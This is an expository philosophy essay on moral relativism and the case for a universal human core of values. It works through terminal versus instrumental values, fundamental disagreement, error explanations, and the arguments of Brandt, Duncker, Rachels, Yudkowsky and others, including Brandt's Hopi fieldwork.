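# Moral relativism and the idea of a universal human core of values

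## What it means for two people to differ in their values

Moral relativism is a family of views that start from the observation that people in different societies, and often in the same one, judge the same conduct differently. The observation is ancient. Herodotus told how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what price would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, as a people called the Callatiae did, and then asked some Callatiae whether they would burn theirs, as the Greeks did. Both groups were horrified. Relativism nonetheless had few adherents until the twentieth century, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*. Then the sociologist William Graham Sumner argued that there is no higher standard by which to judge a society's customs, and students of the anthropologist Franz Boas developed similar ideas. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association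 told the United Nations, which was then debating universal human rights, that values are relative to the culture they come from, though many of the association's own members disagreed.

Other thinkers suspect that people's values differ less than they seem to. People hold false beliefs about what an act will do, invent reasons after reaching a verdict, and judge matters from their own position. These thinkers believe that if all this were corrected, nearly all humans would share a core of values. Their opponents think that people's ultimate ends differ, and can change, even when everyone's beliefs are true. An intermediate position is that people share the same ends but rank them differently. Choosing among these positions requires a way to distinguish differences in values from other kinds of difference.

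### Ends, means and weights

A *terminal value* is something a person values for its own sake. An *instrumental value* is something a person values because they believe it leads to something else they value. English barely distinguishes the two. The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky observes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) that a brother may "want" to save his sister's life and "want" to give her penicillin, though he wants the penicillin only because he expects it to cure her.

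Yudkowsky separates the two with a small model of choice. The chooser gives each outcome a utility, which is a number for how much they want it, and estimates how probable each outcome is under each action. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of utility times probability:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Suppose a brother assigns utility 1 to his sister's survival and 0 to her death. If he believes she has a 0.9 probability of surviving with penicillin and 0.3 without it, then giving her the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. If he comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the probabilities swap and he fights to keep the drug from her. The instrumental value he places on giving her penicillin has reversed, but he still places the same terminal value on her survival.

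A person can value something for its own sake and still give it up to protect other terminal values. The same brother would withhold the penicillin, and grieve, if saving his sister somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. A description of someone's terminal values therefore needs to include how much weight each one has.

In this view, a moral verdict depends on what a person believes an act will bring about and how much weight they give each result. In an invented case, a proposed dam would prevent floods but displace 50 families. Ann counts each life saved as +1 and each displaced family as −0.1. She expects the dam to save 10 lives, so she scores it 10 − 5 = +5 and supports it. Ben uses the same weights but expects it to save only 2 lives, so he scores it 2 − 5 = −3 and opposes it. Once he accepts Ann's estimate, he supports the dam too. Carl shares Ann's estimate but counts each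 displaced family as −0.3, so he scores the dam 10 − 15 = −5 and opposes it. A better flood forecast will not change Carl's mind, because he and Ann already agree on the forecast.

If the dam would save 20 lives, Carl would score it 20 − 15 = +5 and vote with Ann, whose own score would rise to +15. They would vote the same way even though their weights differed as much as before. Ann breaks even at 5 lives (50 × 0.1) and Carl at 15 (50 × 0.3), so they disagree only about dams that they expect to save between 5 and 15 people. Both would oppose a dam that saves 3 lives and support one that saves 30, so a pollster who asked about either dam would find that they agree.

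Agreement or disagreement on one case therefore does not reveal people's weights. A verdict shows only whether the number of lives a person expects to save is greater than 50 times the weight they put on a family, and both numbers are unknown. More cases help. Carl's refusal at 10 lives puts his weight above 0.2, and his support at 20 puts it below 0.4, but only if he believes the figures he hears. If he doubts the 10 and expects 4, his refusal is compatible with Ann's weights.

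The same ambiguity arises when one person's values seem to change over time. Suppose Carl opposes the dam this year and supports it five years from now. By then he may expect the dam to save 20 lives instead of 10, or he may still expect 10 but have lowered the weight he gives a displaced family to 0.1. In ordinary speech, his values have changed either way. But the dispute over a shared core is about terminal values, which change only if he adopts a new weight, not if he just revises his beliefs about floods.

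Real people's values are harder to separate from their beliefs. Carl's weight of 0.3 may partly reflect what he believes. If he weighs displacement heavily because he expects uprooted people to fall ill, part of the weight is instrumental, and evidence about the health of resettled families could change it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about gun control. A person who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may think of lower crime as an end, when they value it as a means to protecting human lives and happiness. Their opponent may value freedom as an end, or as a means to something else. People can't directly inspect how their values depend on one another, so they have to work it out from imagined dilemmas, which can mislead them. Yudkowsky still thinks that some disputes are clearly about ends, and he gives female circumcision as an example. He offers no evidence for this, and defenders of a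 shared core contest claims of this kind.

Ann and Carl care about the same two things, lives and homes. In *Ethics*, the American moral philosopher William Frankena thought that many differences in people's values might take this form. He listed many things that philosophers have held good in themselves, among them knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, security and adventure. He wrote that everyone might find each of these good to some extent, but people would still rank them differently, so that one person's good life has more peace and another's more novelty.

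### When a disagreement is fundamental

A *fundamental disagreement* is a moral disagreement that would remain if both sides agreed on all relevant nonmoral facts and reasoned without error. Ben's disagreement with Ann was not fundamental, but Carl's is, provided that his figure of 0.3 does not depend on a disputed belief.

The standard illustration concerns the killing of aged parents. Richard Brandt, in *Ethical Relativism* (1967), imagines one group that approves of children killing their parents at a certain age or stage of feebleness and another that strongly disapproves. The first group may think the killing necessary for the parent's welfare in the afterlife. In that case both groups could accept one principle, that a child should treat a parent in whatever way the parent's long-run welfare requires, and they would differ only over the facts. Frankena uses the same example in the passage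 that *William Frankena on Relativism* (2011) reprints from his book. (The psychologist Karl Duncker went further and denied that two such societies are even judging the same act.)

Philosophers differ on how much correction a moral disagreement must survive before it counts as a difference in values. Brandt requires the two people to agree about the properties of the thing they are judging. Frankena sets a much stricter test, under which they must be fully enlightened and conceptually clear, share the same factual beliefs and take the same point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the most favourable circumstances that human inquirers could hope to achieve.

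Each condition added to the test lets a defender of the shared core discount more of the recorded disagreements, and a strict enough test will exclude every actual pair of people. Frankena's test came close to doing so. He held that anthropologists had not produced one case that met his conditions, and that nobody could be sure of meeting them even with two people from one culture. He concluded that nobody had proved relativism about moral truth. That seems right, but such a strict test also leaves the shared core unproved, since nobody has observed fully enlightened people agreeing either.

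Brandt saw obstacles even under his milder test. Theft may not be the same act in societies with different systems of property. It is also unclear what would show that a Navajo shares an outsider's view that an act is morally wrong. The evidence might be a Navajo expression that means "morally wrong", a feeling of guilt, or a mere preference, and these need not coincide.

### The three corrections

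Defenders of a shared core propose to correct three things, and each of them enters the dam calculation at a different place.

An *error explanation* of a disagreement traces it to one side's false or missing nonmoral belief, as with Ben's estimate of 2 lives. Disputes over the death penalty are a common example, because people disagree about its effects. If the explanation is right, correcting or supplying that belief should end the dispute.

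Another is *rationalisation*, which means reasoning backwards from a verdict to reasons that would support it. A different Ben might dislike the dam on sight and settle on 2 lives because a low figure suits him. If someone proved to him that the figure is 10, he would bring up the cost or the fish. His beliefs come from his verdict, so correcting them one at a time wouldn't change it. He would have to drop the verdict and work it out afresh.

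The last is the influence of one's own position. Suppose Carl's house is in the valley, and he would weigh a displaced family in a distant country at 0.1, as Ann does. The extra 0.2 then comes from where he lives. Setting the reasoner aside, in this sense, means judging as an *impartial spectator*, someone with no personal stake in the case. Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau have suggested that self-interest helps to explain why ethics has more disagreement than fields where people have less to lose. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) mentions an argument that there are considerable obstacles to showing empirically that self-interest is the source of a disagreement.

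The *shared core* consists of the values, if any, that nearly all humans would still hold after all three corrections. (Asking what a person would value if fully informed, consistent and given time to reflect is called *idealisation*.) People can share a core and still disagree fundamentally. Carl in his valley has made no factual mistake, and his disagreement with Ann is fundamental unless partiality counts as an error of reasoning. Yet the disagreement would vanish if he judged as a spectator. People might also share a core and disagree fundamentally about everything outside it.

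### Descriptive, metaethical and normative relativism

Brandt and Frankena distinguished three claims called relativism. *Descriptive relativism* is the factual claim that some people or societies disagree fundamentally. *Metaethical relativism* is the claim that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a person's or a society's standards. *Normative relativism* is a claim about what people ought to do. In one version that Brandt examines, it is wrong for a member of a society to do something if that society's moral principles imply that it is wrong. Writers use the term "normative relativism" loosely. Gilbert Harman, in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, applies it to the view that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands, and others apply it to the view that nobody should judge or interfere with another culture.

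None of the three forms of relativism follows from another by logic alone. Descriptive relativism, the claim that people disagree about morality, does not establish metaethical relativism, the claim that there is no single moral truth. People also disagree about how human beings came to exist, and one account may still be correct. Even if a moral disagreement is fundamental, a person could conclude that nobody has moral knowledge, or that moral judgements are neither true nor false. Neither conclusion is metaethical relativism.

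Descriptive relativism can be evidence for metaethical relativism, but the argument also needs a premise about how moral judgements are justified. Brandt tried out the premise that the only reasonable way to correct someone's moral appraisal is to show that they would judge otherwise if they were impartial and vividly informed of the facts. Suppose some people regard equal welfare as a basic right while others are indifferent to it, and both groups have the same beliefs about what equality is and what it would lead to. If both are already impartial, this method cannot settle their disagreement. Brandt thought that this might lead one to accept, cautiously, that not every moral dispute can be resolved by that method.

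Universal agreement on moral standards would not refute metaethical relativism either, because a philosopher could still maintain that moral judgements are true only relative to standards. One argument for this view starts from the idea that all truth is relative to a conceptual framework, and does not rely on moral disagreement. However, few people would bother to defend metaethical relativism if every society had the same standards.

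Neither claim implies anything about how people should act. As Frankena points out, a person can believe that everyone ought to treat people equally while admitting that others reject this principle and that it cannot be justified to them. Metaethical relativism does not by itself require tolerance. If moral truth varies between societies, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in one society and false in the next. Bernard Williams disparaged the common inference from relativism to tolerance as "vulgar relativism". David Wong defends both metaethical relativism and tolerance, but he bases tolerance on a separate principle, roughly that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them.

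Normative relativism does not imply the other two claims either. "Everyone ought to follow the standards of their own society" could be an absolute truth. It could also be true if all societies had the same standards, although Brandt remarks that there would then be no point in asserting it.

Some of the appeal of normative relativism comes from confusing standards with circumstances. Ann supports a dam that saves 10 lives and would oppose one that saves 2, but her weights are the same in both cases. Brandt explains family duties in a similar way. Where a society expects a son to look after his father, the son does seem to owe him care, partly because nobody else will provide it if he doesn't. The expectation has changed his situation. But a society's mere disapproval of tennis on Sundays does not seem to make it wrong to play.

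### Whether a shared core would prove moral realism

Moral realists believe that moral truths exist independently of human minds, but "independently" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of cars, which need creatures with minds to design and build them but continue to exist without anyone's mental activity. Realists mean roughly that slavery would be wrong whatever anyone desired, believed or practised.

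Even if the three corrections left nearly everyone with the same core values, the agreement could have causes other than moral facts. Brandt noted that a society could hardly survive without some way of rearing children, dividing labour and avoiding serious insecurity. Such needs would make people's values more alike whether or not there were any moral facts. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that moral codes reflect ways of life, so that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously. Some realists would see the agreement as support for their view, as they already do with the growing agreement about slavery, but it gives them no support if a theory like Mackie's explains moral agreement as well as it explains disagreement.

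Hanno Sauer, in *The Argument from Agreement* (2019), counts agreement as evidence against moral realism. He argues that if mind-independent moral facts existed, we would expect a great deal of moral disagreement, and that because we find little, there are no such facts. The more familiar argument against realism assumes that such facts would have led people to agree by now. Realism alone does not seem to predict either result, because how much agreement we should expect depends on how easily people can discover the moral facts. For the same reason, the lack of a shared core of values would not refute realism. A realist could answer that the facts are hard to discover and that some people have missed them.

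## The case that most moral differences come from error

In 1939 Karl Duncker published an enquiry into ethical relativism. He accepted that moral values vary between societies and change over time, but did not think it followed that people hold different principles. Duncker belonged to the Gestalt school of psychology, which held that people grasp things as parts of a whole, so the same element can look different in a new setting. He asked whether a practice that one group accepts and another condemns has the same meaning for both.

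He used "meaning" to refer to the features of the situation that matter to the people acting in it, as they understand it. Two groups disagree fundamentally if they understand a practice in the same way and still judge it in opposite ways. But if their understanding differs wherever their verdicts differ, they are judging different things and may share a principle.

Duncker's example was lending at interest. In biblical times a lender who charged interest committed the sin of usury, and today banks charge it openly. Duncker attributed the change to the purpose of the loans. Early borrowers mostly borrowed out of dire need, whereas under capitalism people borrow to finance production. Suppose a farmer whose harvest has failed borrows 100 coins to feed his family and must repay 120. The lender gains 20 coins from the family's hunger. If a merchant borrows 100 coins, turns them into 150 and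 repays 120, he keeps 30, and the lender's 20 is a share of the profit that the loan made possible. Under the single principle that nobody should exploit another person's desperation, the first loan is wrong and the second is permissible. Duncker concluded that lending money had taken on a second meaning, which people judged differently, while their view of usury had stayed the same.

The biblical critics of usury and modern bankers may both be right about the loans of their own time, so neither need have made a factual mistake. The mistake, if there is one, is made by an observer who sees a single practice, lending at interest, and infers that people's values have changed.

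In *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, the psychologist Ragsdale extends Duncker's analysis to abortion. Opponents of abortion generally regard the fetus as a fully human being and supporters of abortion rights generally don't, so the act has a different meaning for each side. This case is less clear than the case of the loans. Two people can agree about every stage of fetal development and still disagree about whether a fetus is "fully human", because the phrase may express a judgement about how people ought to treat it. If so, the difference in meaning is itself a moral disagreement.

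A similar problem threatens Duncker's general claim that valuations differ only where meanings differ. A defender could protect it from any counterexample by redescribing the act so that the two sides seem to be judging different things. To test the claim, a researcher has to find out what something means to people separately from how they value it. Ragsdale partly did this with the Rokeach Value Survey, a questionnaire in which people rank value terms by personal importance. Its designer, Milton Rokeach, assumed that each term meant the same to everyone. Ragsdale asked people to interpret the terms they had ranked, and found that the equality one person put first was very different from the equality another put last. So people who rank equality differently may not be ranking the same thing. But the finding doesn't show whether the interpretation or the ranking came first, since someone who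 already dislikes equality may describe it unflatteringly.

### Asch's charge against both sides

The Gestalt psychologist Solomon Asch developed the argument in 1952. His view, which he called "relational determination", was that the value people place on an act depends on what it means to them, which in turn depends on its context. Relativism, as he defined it, requires that people can attach opposed evaluations to an identical situation.

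Asch thought that relativists shared a mistake with their traditional opponents, the absolutists. An absolutist holds that some acts, such as killing a parent, are wrong in themselves, whatever the circumstances. When anthropologists report societies that approve of killing parents, the relativist concludes that there are no fixed principles. Both treat "killing a parent" as having the same meaning in every context. Asch traced this habit to elementarism, the assumption that the mind is made of separate units that do not affect one another. Since both camps assume this, each thinks the other is the only alternative and "rests its case on the failure of the other".

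The charge is fair against anyone who infers relativism from a list of strange customs. It doesn't apply to a relativist who uses Brandt's definition, because Brandt already required the two people to agree about the properties of the thing they are judging. Such a relativist can accept everything Asch wrote about context and still claim that some disagreements remain. A general principle about meaning can't establish how many remain, because that depends on the particular cases. Ragsdale (2021) later restated the argument in *Relational Determination in Interpersonal and Intrapsychic Experience*, writing that value differences "need not" be fundamental, which is as much as the argument supports.

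### Beliefs, hardship and survival

The American philosopher James Rachels gave the argument its textbook form in *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986). He pointed out that a society's customs depend on its values, its religious and factual beliefs, and the physical conditions in which its members live. Two societies with the same values can therefore have opposite customs.

One of his examples is a society whose members refuse to eat cows, even when they are short of food, because they believe that the souls of the dead live on in animals and that a cow might be somebody's grandmother. People elsewhere eat beef, but they would not eat their grandmothers either, so the two societies disagree about whether a cow can have a dead person's soul.

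Hardship, like differences in belief, can lead people who share the same values to act differently. Travellers reported that Inuit families sometimes killed healthy newborn babies, especially girls, and that their neighbours did not blame them. Rachels denied that this showed less love for children. Mothers nursed each child for several years, and a family on the move could carry only so many infants. The men hunted for food and often died young, so a group that raised all its girls would have had far more women than men. Parents also first tried to find a couple to adopt the baby. Rachels concluded that the Inuit valued their children's lives as other people do but faced a choice that most parents never face.

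Rachels's second argument is that some rules are necessary for any society to exist. Human infants are helpless for years, so a group that did not care for its young would die out. If people had no reason to expect the truth from one another, there would be little point in talking. If they could kill one another at will, nobody would feel safe enough to cooperate. Rachels inferred that every lasting society must protect its young, expect honesty and forbid murder, though societies may recognise different exceptions. The sociologist Ellwood, in *Ethics Are Culturally Relative*, had earlier described morality similarly, as "a standard of conduct which necessities of social survival require". As his title suggests, a relativist can use the idea too, since groups will need different rules if they need different things to survive.

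The first of Rachels's arguments shows that opposed customs are weak evidence of opposed values. The second gives a positive reason to expect some agreement, but only about a small set of rules. A society can forbid murder among its own members while it raids its neighbours and enslaves the captives, and many societies did this for centuries without collapsing. The argument leaves open whom the rules cover and what counts as an exception, which is what people argue about. A society's need for a rule also doesn't show that its members value the rule for its own sake. They might tell the truth only because honesty benefits them, which would make honesty an instrumental value and not part of the shared core. Care for children is a better candidate, since few parents look after a baby in order to keep society going.

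### What moral realists expect

Moral realists, who need to explain why so many people fail to see moral truths, can also point to false beliefs. Richard Boyd made the boldest claim, in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988). He expected that if people agreed on the nonmoral questions, almost all of their disagreement about everyday moral issues would disappear. He thought the good was roughly whatever satisfies important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, and that these goods tend to support one another. On this theory, much of ethics depends on how people and societies work. A dispute about unemployment benefits, for instance, would depend on whether they discourage people from working and on what poverty does to children.

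In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink thought that a realist need only hold that people could in principle resolve most genuine moral disputes, partly by getting the facts right and partly by making their moral beliefs fit together. He allowed that a few disputes might have no single right answer. Russ Shafer-Landau also expects agreement on the facts to remove much moral disagreement. But his realism does not depend on this, because he thinks moral truths could exist even if ideally placed people went on disagreeing about them.

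The difference between "almost all" and "much" matters because even if factual agreement ended nine disputes in ten, the tenth might be the one people care about most. All three philosophers were making forecasts, which they supported mainly with general theories and selected examples.

### Being wrong about one's own morality

In the arguments so far, people are wrong about the world or about one another's situation. Yudkowsky (2008) claimed in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that they can also be wrong about their own ends. He was answering an objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell, in which Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob means only that his own morality prohibits abortion, then his statement is true as long as it does. Sally can hardly dispute that, so the two don't seem to disagree.

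Yudkowsky began his reply by saying that two people disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and one of them could be mistaken about it. Chappell had assumed that nobody could dispute what Bob's morality prohibits. Yudkowsky thought this would be true only if Bob's morality were a list of verdicts that Bob could read off. He proposed that a person's morality is instead what would follow from their starting standards if someone worked them out completely. The standards are compact, but their implications are vast, and nobody sees all of them.

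He compared this to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a short table of rules. One such machine has only six states and two symbols, yet it writes more than 10^1439 ones before it stops. Someone could study the whole table and still be unable to tell what the machine will do. A simpler example is a person who knows what a prime number is but believes that 91 is prime. They are wrong by their own definition, because 91 is 7 × 13.

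Bob can be wrong about abortion in the same way, and Yudkowsky listed several ways in which it could happen.

- **False facts.** Bob may believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. Learning otherwise might change his instrumental values but would leave his terminal values alone.
- **Bad generalisations about ends.** Bob may have decided what makes something a person while he was confused about consciousness. If he understood it, he would no longer define a person by phrases like "the beginning of life", and he would state different rules about which beings matter for their own sake.
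- **Unnoticed influences.** Bob may have been raised a Christian and now reject that influence on his judgement. Without his knowing it, his upbringing still tilts the balance when he weighs the considerations for and against abortion.
- **Mistaken views of where morality comes from.** Bob may believe that God's word determines what is right and that God has forbidden abortion. He then adopts moral rules that he would not have adopted if he had understood the universe correctly.

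Only the first of these is an error explanation in the ordinary sense. The others can also treat an apparent difference in ends as an error. In the invented dispute over the dam, Carl weighed a displaced family at 0.3 and Ann weighed it at 0.1, which looked like a difference in ends. On Yudkowsky's account, Carl could be wrong about the 0.3 itself. Perhaps he misread his own concern for families, or absorbed the figure from an uncle he no longer trusts, and his standards would lead him to 0.1 if he worked them out.

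Sally and Bob disagree, then, if their standards would unfold in similar ways on this question, because then at least one of them has misjudged the result. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Sally expects that most humans would agree with her if they knew the same facts and had heard the same arguments. Bob expects the reverse. They also admit that they could both be wrong about having a common standard. In that case they would be like two machines, one built to make paperclips and the other to make pencils, which act differently without disagreeing about anything. Yudkowsky thought it extreme to say this of another human being. He wrote that even a psychopath shares our moral standards if, when fully informed, the psychopath would choose to take a pill that cured the condition. Yudkowsky would take such a pill himself if he learned that his ability to care about people was damaged. One commenter replied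 that he would want it only because he already cares about people.

Chappell replied too. He granted that the account fits everyday moral argument, but he asked which facts settle what Bob's morality is. If they are facts about what Bob would believe after hearing all the evidence and arguments, then an incurably stubborn Bob could never be wrong, because no argument would move him. The account therefore needs a procedure for correcting people that does more than persuade them, and different procedures may give different answers. (Yudkowsky offered his own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, as one.)

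The account establishes that people could be mistaken about their own ends, but it is harder to find out how often they are. Anyone with the right instruments can check whether a fetus is aware of its surroundings, but to check whether Bob is mistaken about his ends, we would have to know what he would value if he understood consciousness, and nobody fully understands consciousness.

### The argument from common biology

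In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives a biological reason to expect that Bob's and Sally's standards would not develop in quite different directions, though they might. He starts from complex adaptations, meaning biological machinery that needs many genes working together. Suppose that one such adaptation needs six genes, each present independently in 10% of the population. The chance that a given person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The genes would almost never produce the working machinery, so they would bring almost no advantage and would not spread.

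Complex machinery must evolve one gene at a time. A gene that works only in the presence of an earlier one spreads widely only when nearly everyone has the earlier one. By the time an adaptation involves dozens of genes, every member of the species has some version of it, except those in whom a mutation has disabled it. Individuals still differ, but in simple ways, as one bird may have smoother feathers than another though both have wings. The exception is sex, because males and females persist side by side and natural selection can push them in opposite directions. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) make a scholarly version of this argument in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, and use it to explain how human nature can be universal although every person is genetically unique.

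Yudkowsky applies this to the brain. He cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes telling stories, making promises and sexual jealousy. He adds that people in every known culture show joy, fear and anger with the same facial expressions. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that if humans did fall into groups with truly different moral values, he would expect the groups to be men and women, adults and children, or people with particular kinds of brain damage, not Muslims and Christians.

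Some readers disputed the biology. One pointed out that natural selection can preserve several variants of a gene indefinitely if each is an advantage when rare, as happens with some genes for resisting disease. The reader also noted that a gene can spread when only a fifth of the population has the gene it depends on, if it doesn't harm the rest. These objections weaken the claim that complex machinery must be universal but don't overturn it.

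A larger difficulty is that people with the same machinery can still have different values. One reader who defended the argument suggested that everyone has the machinery for empathy, but that its strength may vary as height does. Such differences are enough to produce a disagreement like Ann and Carl's.

Culture raises a further problem. Yudkowsky accepted in the comments that his argument does not apply to ideas, because people can change many parts of an idea at once, while evolution works gene by gene. Another reader imagined a machine that copies whatever object it is first handed. Two identical machines, one handed a paperclip and the other a pencil, would permanently pursue different goals. If people acquire some of their terminal values from early experience in this way, a common biology would lead to different values in different places.

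A commenter named Roko argued the point using abortion as an example. He said that evolution gave humans common reactions of disgust and approval, but only to situations that their ancestors often met. People have to judge a new situation by comparing it with an old one, so those who liken abortion to helping a member of the tribe will accept it, and those who liken it to infanticide will reject it. Yudkowsky asked why people with the same reactions would direct them at different targets once they knew everything about the fetus. He added that a number of hunter-gatherer tribes practise infanticide as birth control. That practice is a problem both for Roko's comparison and for anyone who expects common biology to settle what people think about killing infants.

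### Principles that people bend

In 2018 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued against the popular belief that the political left and right have such different values that they can only fight. His test case was foreign aid. Some people hold as a basic principle that a country should spend its money only on its own citizens, while others hold that foreigners matter exactly as much as fellow citizens. This looks like as fundamental a disagreement as any.

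Alexander observed that almost nobody follows either principle very far. He had never heard anyone in the second group seriously propose spending most of the budget of Medicaid, the American health programme for the poor, on clinics in Africa, where a dollar would do much more good. Some people in the first group give money to disaster victims abroad, and when the American government helped Japan after the 2011 tsunami, he heard nobody complain that the money should have been spent at home.

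He explained this with two imaginary men who behave in nearly the same way but hold opposite principles. Each cares more about his wife than about a stranger, and each gives a small amount to the poor in Africa. The first dismisses his feelings about his wife as noise, generalises from the donation and concludes that we must help everyone equally. The second dismisses the donation, generalises from his feelings about his wife and concludes that those closest to us come first.

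Alexander even thought it possible that the hijackers of September 11, 2001 had the same values as he did. If he had believed that their version of Islam was literally true, that the West was destroying it and that a spectacular attack would set off a worldwide uprising, he might have been prepared to sacrifice himself too. He did not claim to know that the hijackers thought this way. But he would not take a terrorist's word that he placed no value on American lives, because the same man might still push an American child out of the way of a falling anvil.

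Error plainly explains the hijackers as Alexander imagines them. The two husbands instead summarise their own values wrongly, much as Bob does when he generalises badly about personhood, though neither is wrong about Africa or his wife. The example gives a good reason to distrust the principles people profess. It does not show that the underlying feelings are equally strong in everyone, which Alexander did not claim, or that better information would lead people to agree. He noted that many liberals who said they could not understand opposition to immigration had opposed it themselves ten years earlier, and he attributed the change to political convenience.

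Alexander also described one disagreement that he thought was fundamental. He and a former girlfriend held almost identical views on politics and philosophy, but she thought it good to bring additional happy people into existence and he did not. They debated it about a dozen times without getting any closer to agreement. He concluded that everyone's values differ from everyone else's in small, changeable ways, and perhaps in a few deep ones, which need not follow party lines.

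### The missing data

A reader called Virge made the most direct challenge to Yudkowsky in the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. Virge asked how sure he was that most moral disagreements come from missing information, an inability to think it through, or some defect in the person, and what data had persuaded him. Virge suspected that he was making his conclusion true by definition. If every human who would not converge counts as defective, then all non-defective humans converge, however much people differ. Virge compared moral dispositions to sexual orientation. People had long treated homosexuality as a fault to be repaired, when it was part of the ordinary range of human variation, and moral dispositions might vary in the same way.

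Yudkowsky answered that he did not "claim to be sure at all". He denied having said that all humans would end up with the same morality, and said only that people typically underestimate how alike they are. He thought they confuse disputes about means with disputes about ends, demonise their enemies, and take the divisions of their own time too seriously. Archimedes of Syracuse, he suggested, must have been sure that his city had enormously important philosophical differences with the attacking Romans, though hardly anyone today could name one.

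These are reasons to doubt that a seemingly fundamental disagreement is one, but they are not the data Virge wanted. Duncker's loans and Rachels's cow do not provide that data either, because both men chose their examples to show how a difference in belief or circumstance can look like a difference in values. A claim about most disagreements needs a sample that was not chosen to make that point.

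The error view also needs evidence that false beliefs cause the moral judgments. Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people are slaves by nature, but he may have believed this because he already accepted slavery. Ignorance of what slaves suffer is also a weak general explanation. Many Romans were former slaves, and Roman soldiers knew that the enemy might enslave them after a defeat, yet few Romans seem to have thought slavery wrong. A defender of the error view has to name the false belief that kept them from condemning it, and show that people who give up such a belief change their moral judgment.

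Finally, anyone who defends the view that most moral differences come from error has to say in advance which errors count and how to detect them. Suppose Bob and Sally come to agree on everything about the fetus and still disagree about abortion. The defender can blame Bob's upbringing. If Bob turns out to have had the same upbringing as Sally, the defender can blame a confusion about consciousness that neither of them has noticed. Unless some result would count as a fundamental disagreement, their failure to agree can never be evidence against the view, and their agreement would be little evidence for it.

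## The case that people's ultimate ends differ

To show that people's ultimate ends differ, one has to find moral disagreements that differences in factual belief don't explain. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, lists some that relativists put forward: whether it is right to eat animals, what moral status a fetus has, and whether it is right to sacrifice one innocent person for the sake of a hundred more. The sacrifice is the clearest example because the facts are stipulated. Everyone who considers it knows how many people will die either way, and they still give different answers. But the case is imagined, and people may answer real ones differently. Richard Brandt looked for a real disagreement that differences in factual belief couldn't explain.

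### Brandt among the Hopi

Brandt found that anthropologists often recorded what a people approved of but too little about the beliefs behind the approval. He therefore did his own fieldwork among the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest, and published the results as *Hopi Ethics* in 1954.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes Brandt's best-known finding. Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them as "pets" on a string. The children played roughly with the birds, and few of the birds lived long. One Hopi told Brandt, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this." Brandt expected many white Americans to object.

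He then looked for a belief that would explain the difference. His Hopi informants accepted that birds feel pain, so they were not making a factual mistake about this that, if corrected, might end the disagreement. Nor did they believe that animals are rewarded in the afterlife for what they suffer, which might have led them to think that the game did the bird no harm in the long run. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude".

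In the terms of the dam example, a Hopi adult and a disapproving outsider both expect the game to amuse a child and kill a bird, but they judge that outcome differently. This made the case a candidate for fundamental disagreement.

It was only a candidate, because Brandt had failed to find an explanatory belief but had not shown that none existed. His general conclusion, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was only that groups "do sometimes make divergent appraisals when they have identical beliefs about the objects", which leaves room for agreement on other matters. The philosopher John Ladd did similar fieldwork among the Navajo, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* describes his conclusions about disagreement as somewhat more optimistic than Brandt's.

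Brandt also reported that the Hopi recognised a weak principle of concern for animals, so he had not found people who were indifferent to animal suffering. In 1976 he argued that human psychology makes us care about animal suffering unless we wrongly believe that animals suffer little. If so, and the Hopi had no such belief, then they cared about the birds but gave them less weight than an outsider would.

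The Hopi and their critics could also have had more in common than the children's game with birds suggests. Adults who did not object to the game had not necessarily judged it to be right. A person can also know that a bird feels pain without vividly imagining the pain, and Brandt himself thought that vivid information could change a moral appraisal. Many white Americans who would have condemned the game hunted and fished for sport, so it is unclear that they valued animals more highly in general. However, none of these points identifies the false belief needed to explain the disagreement as an error.

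### Whether the two sides judge the same act

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), questioned whether the Hopi and their critics were judging the same thing. She took up Duncker's idea that the meaning of a practice depends on its situation, and argued that institutions, utterances and behaviour all have meanings specific to their culture. An outsider may see a child tormenting an animal where a Hopi adult sees something else. Moody-Adams thought this was an "insuperable" difficulty for anyone who claims to have found an intractable disagreement between cultures.

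The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if interviews and observation cannot establish that two cultures disagree, they cannot establish that the cultures agree either, so defenders of a shared core would lose their evidence too. It also calls her pessimism excessive, because a careful interviewer can learn a good deal about what an act means to people. That seems right in general, but it does not settle the case of the birds, because Brandt asked about pain and the afterlife and could still have missed a meaning he did not think to ask about.

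Donald Davidson's objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would rule out extensive moral disagreement without any fieldwork. Suppose a translator thinks a foreign word means "tree", but the speakers keep using it to say things that are false of trees. Eventually the translator should conclude that the word means something else. Davidson thought that we can interpret other people only by assuming that they agree with us about most things. He applied this to values too, so if a society seems to reject all our values, we have probably misunderstood its language.

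One reply to Davidson is that moral words may be more like "amusing" than like "tree". People laugh at very different things, and a traveller who hears strangers laugh at a dull joke does not conclude that he has mistranslated their word for "funny". Even if Davidson was right about values, his argument might establish agreement only on very basic ones. Two societies could agree that suffering is bad and disagree about how much trouble people should take to spare a bird pain.

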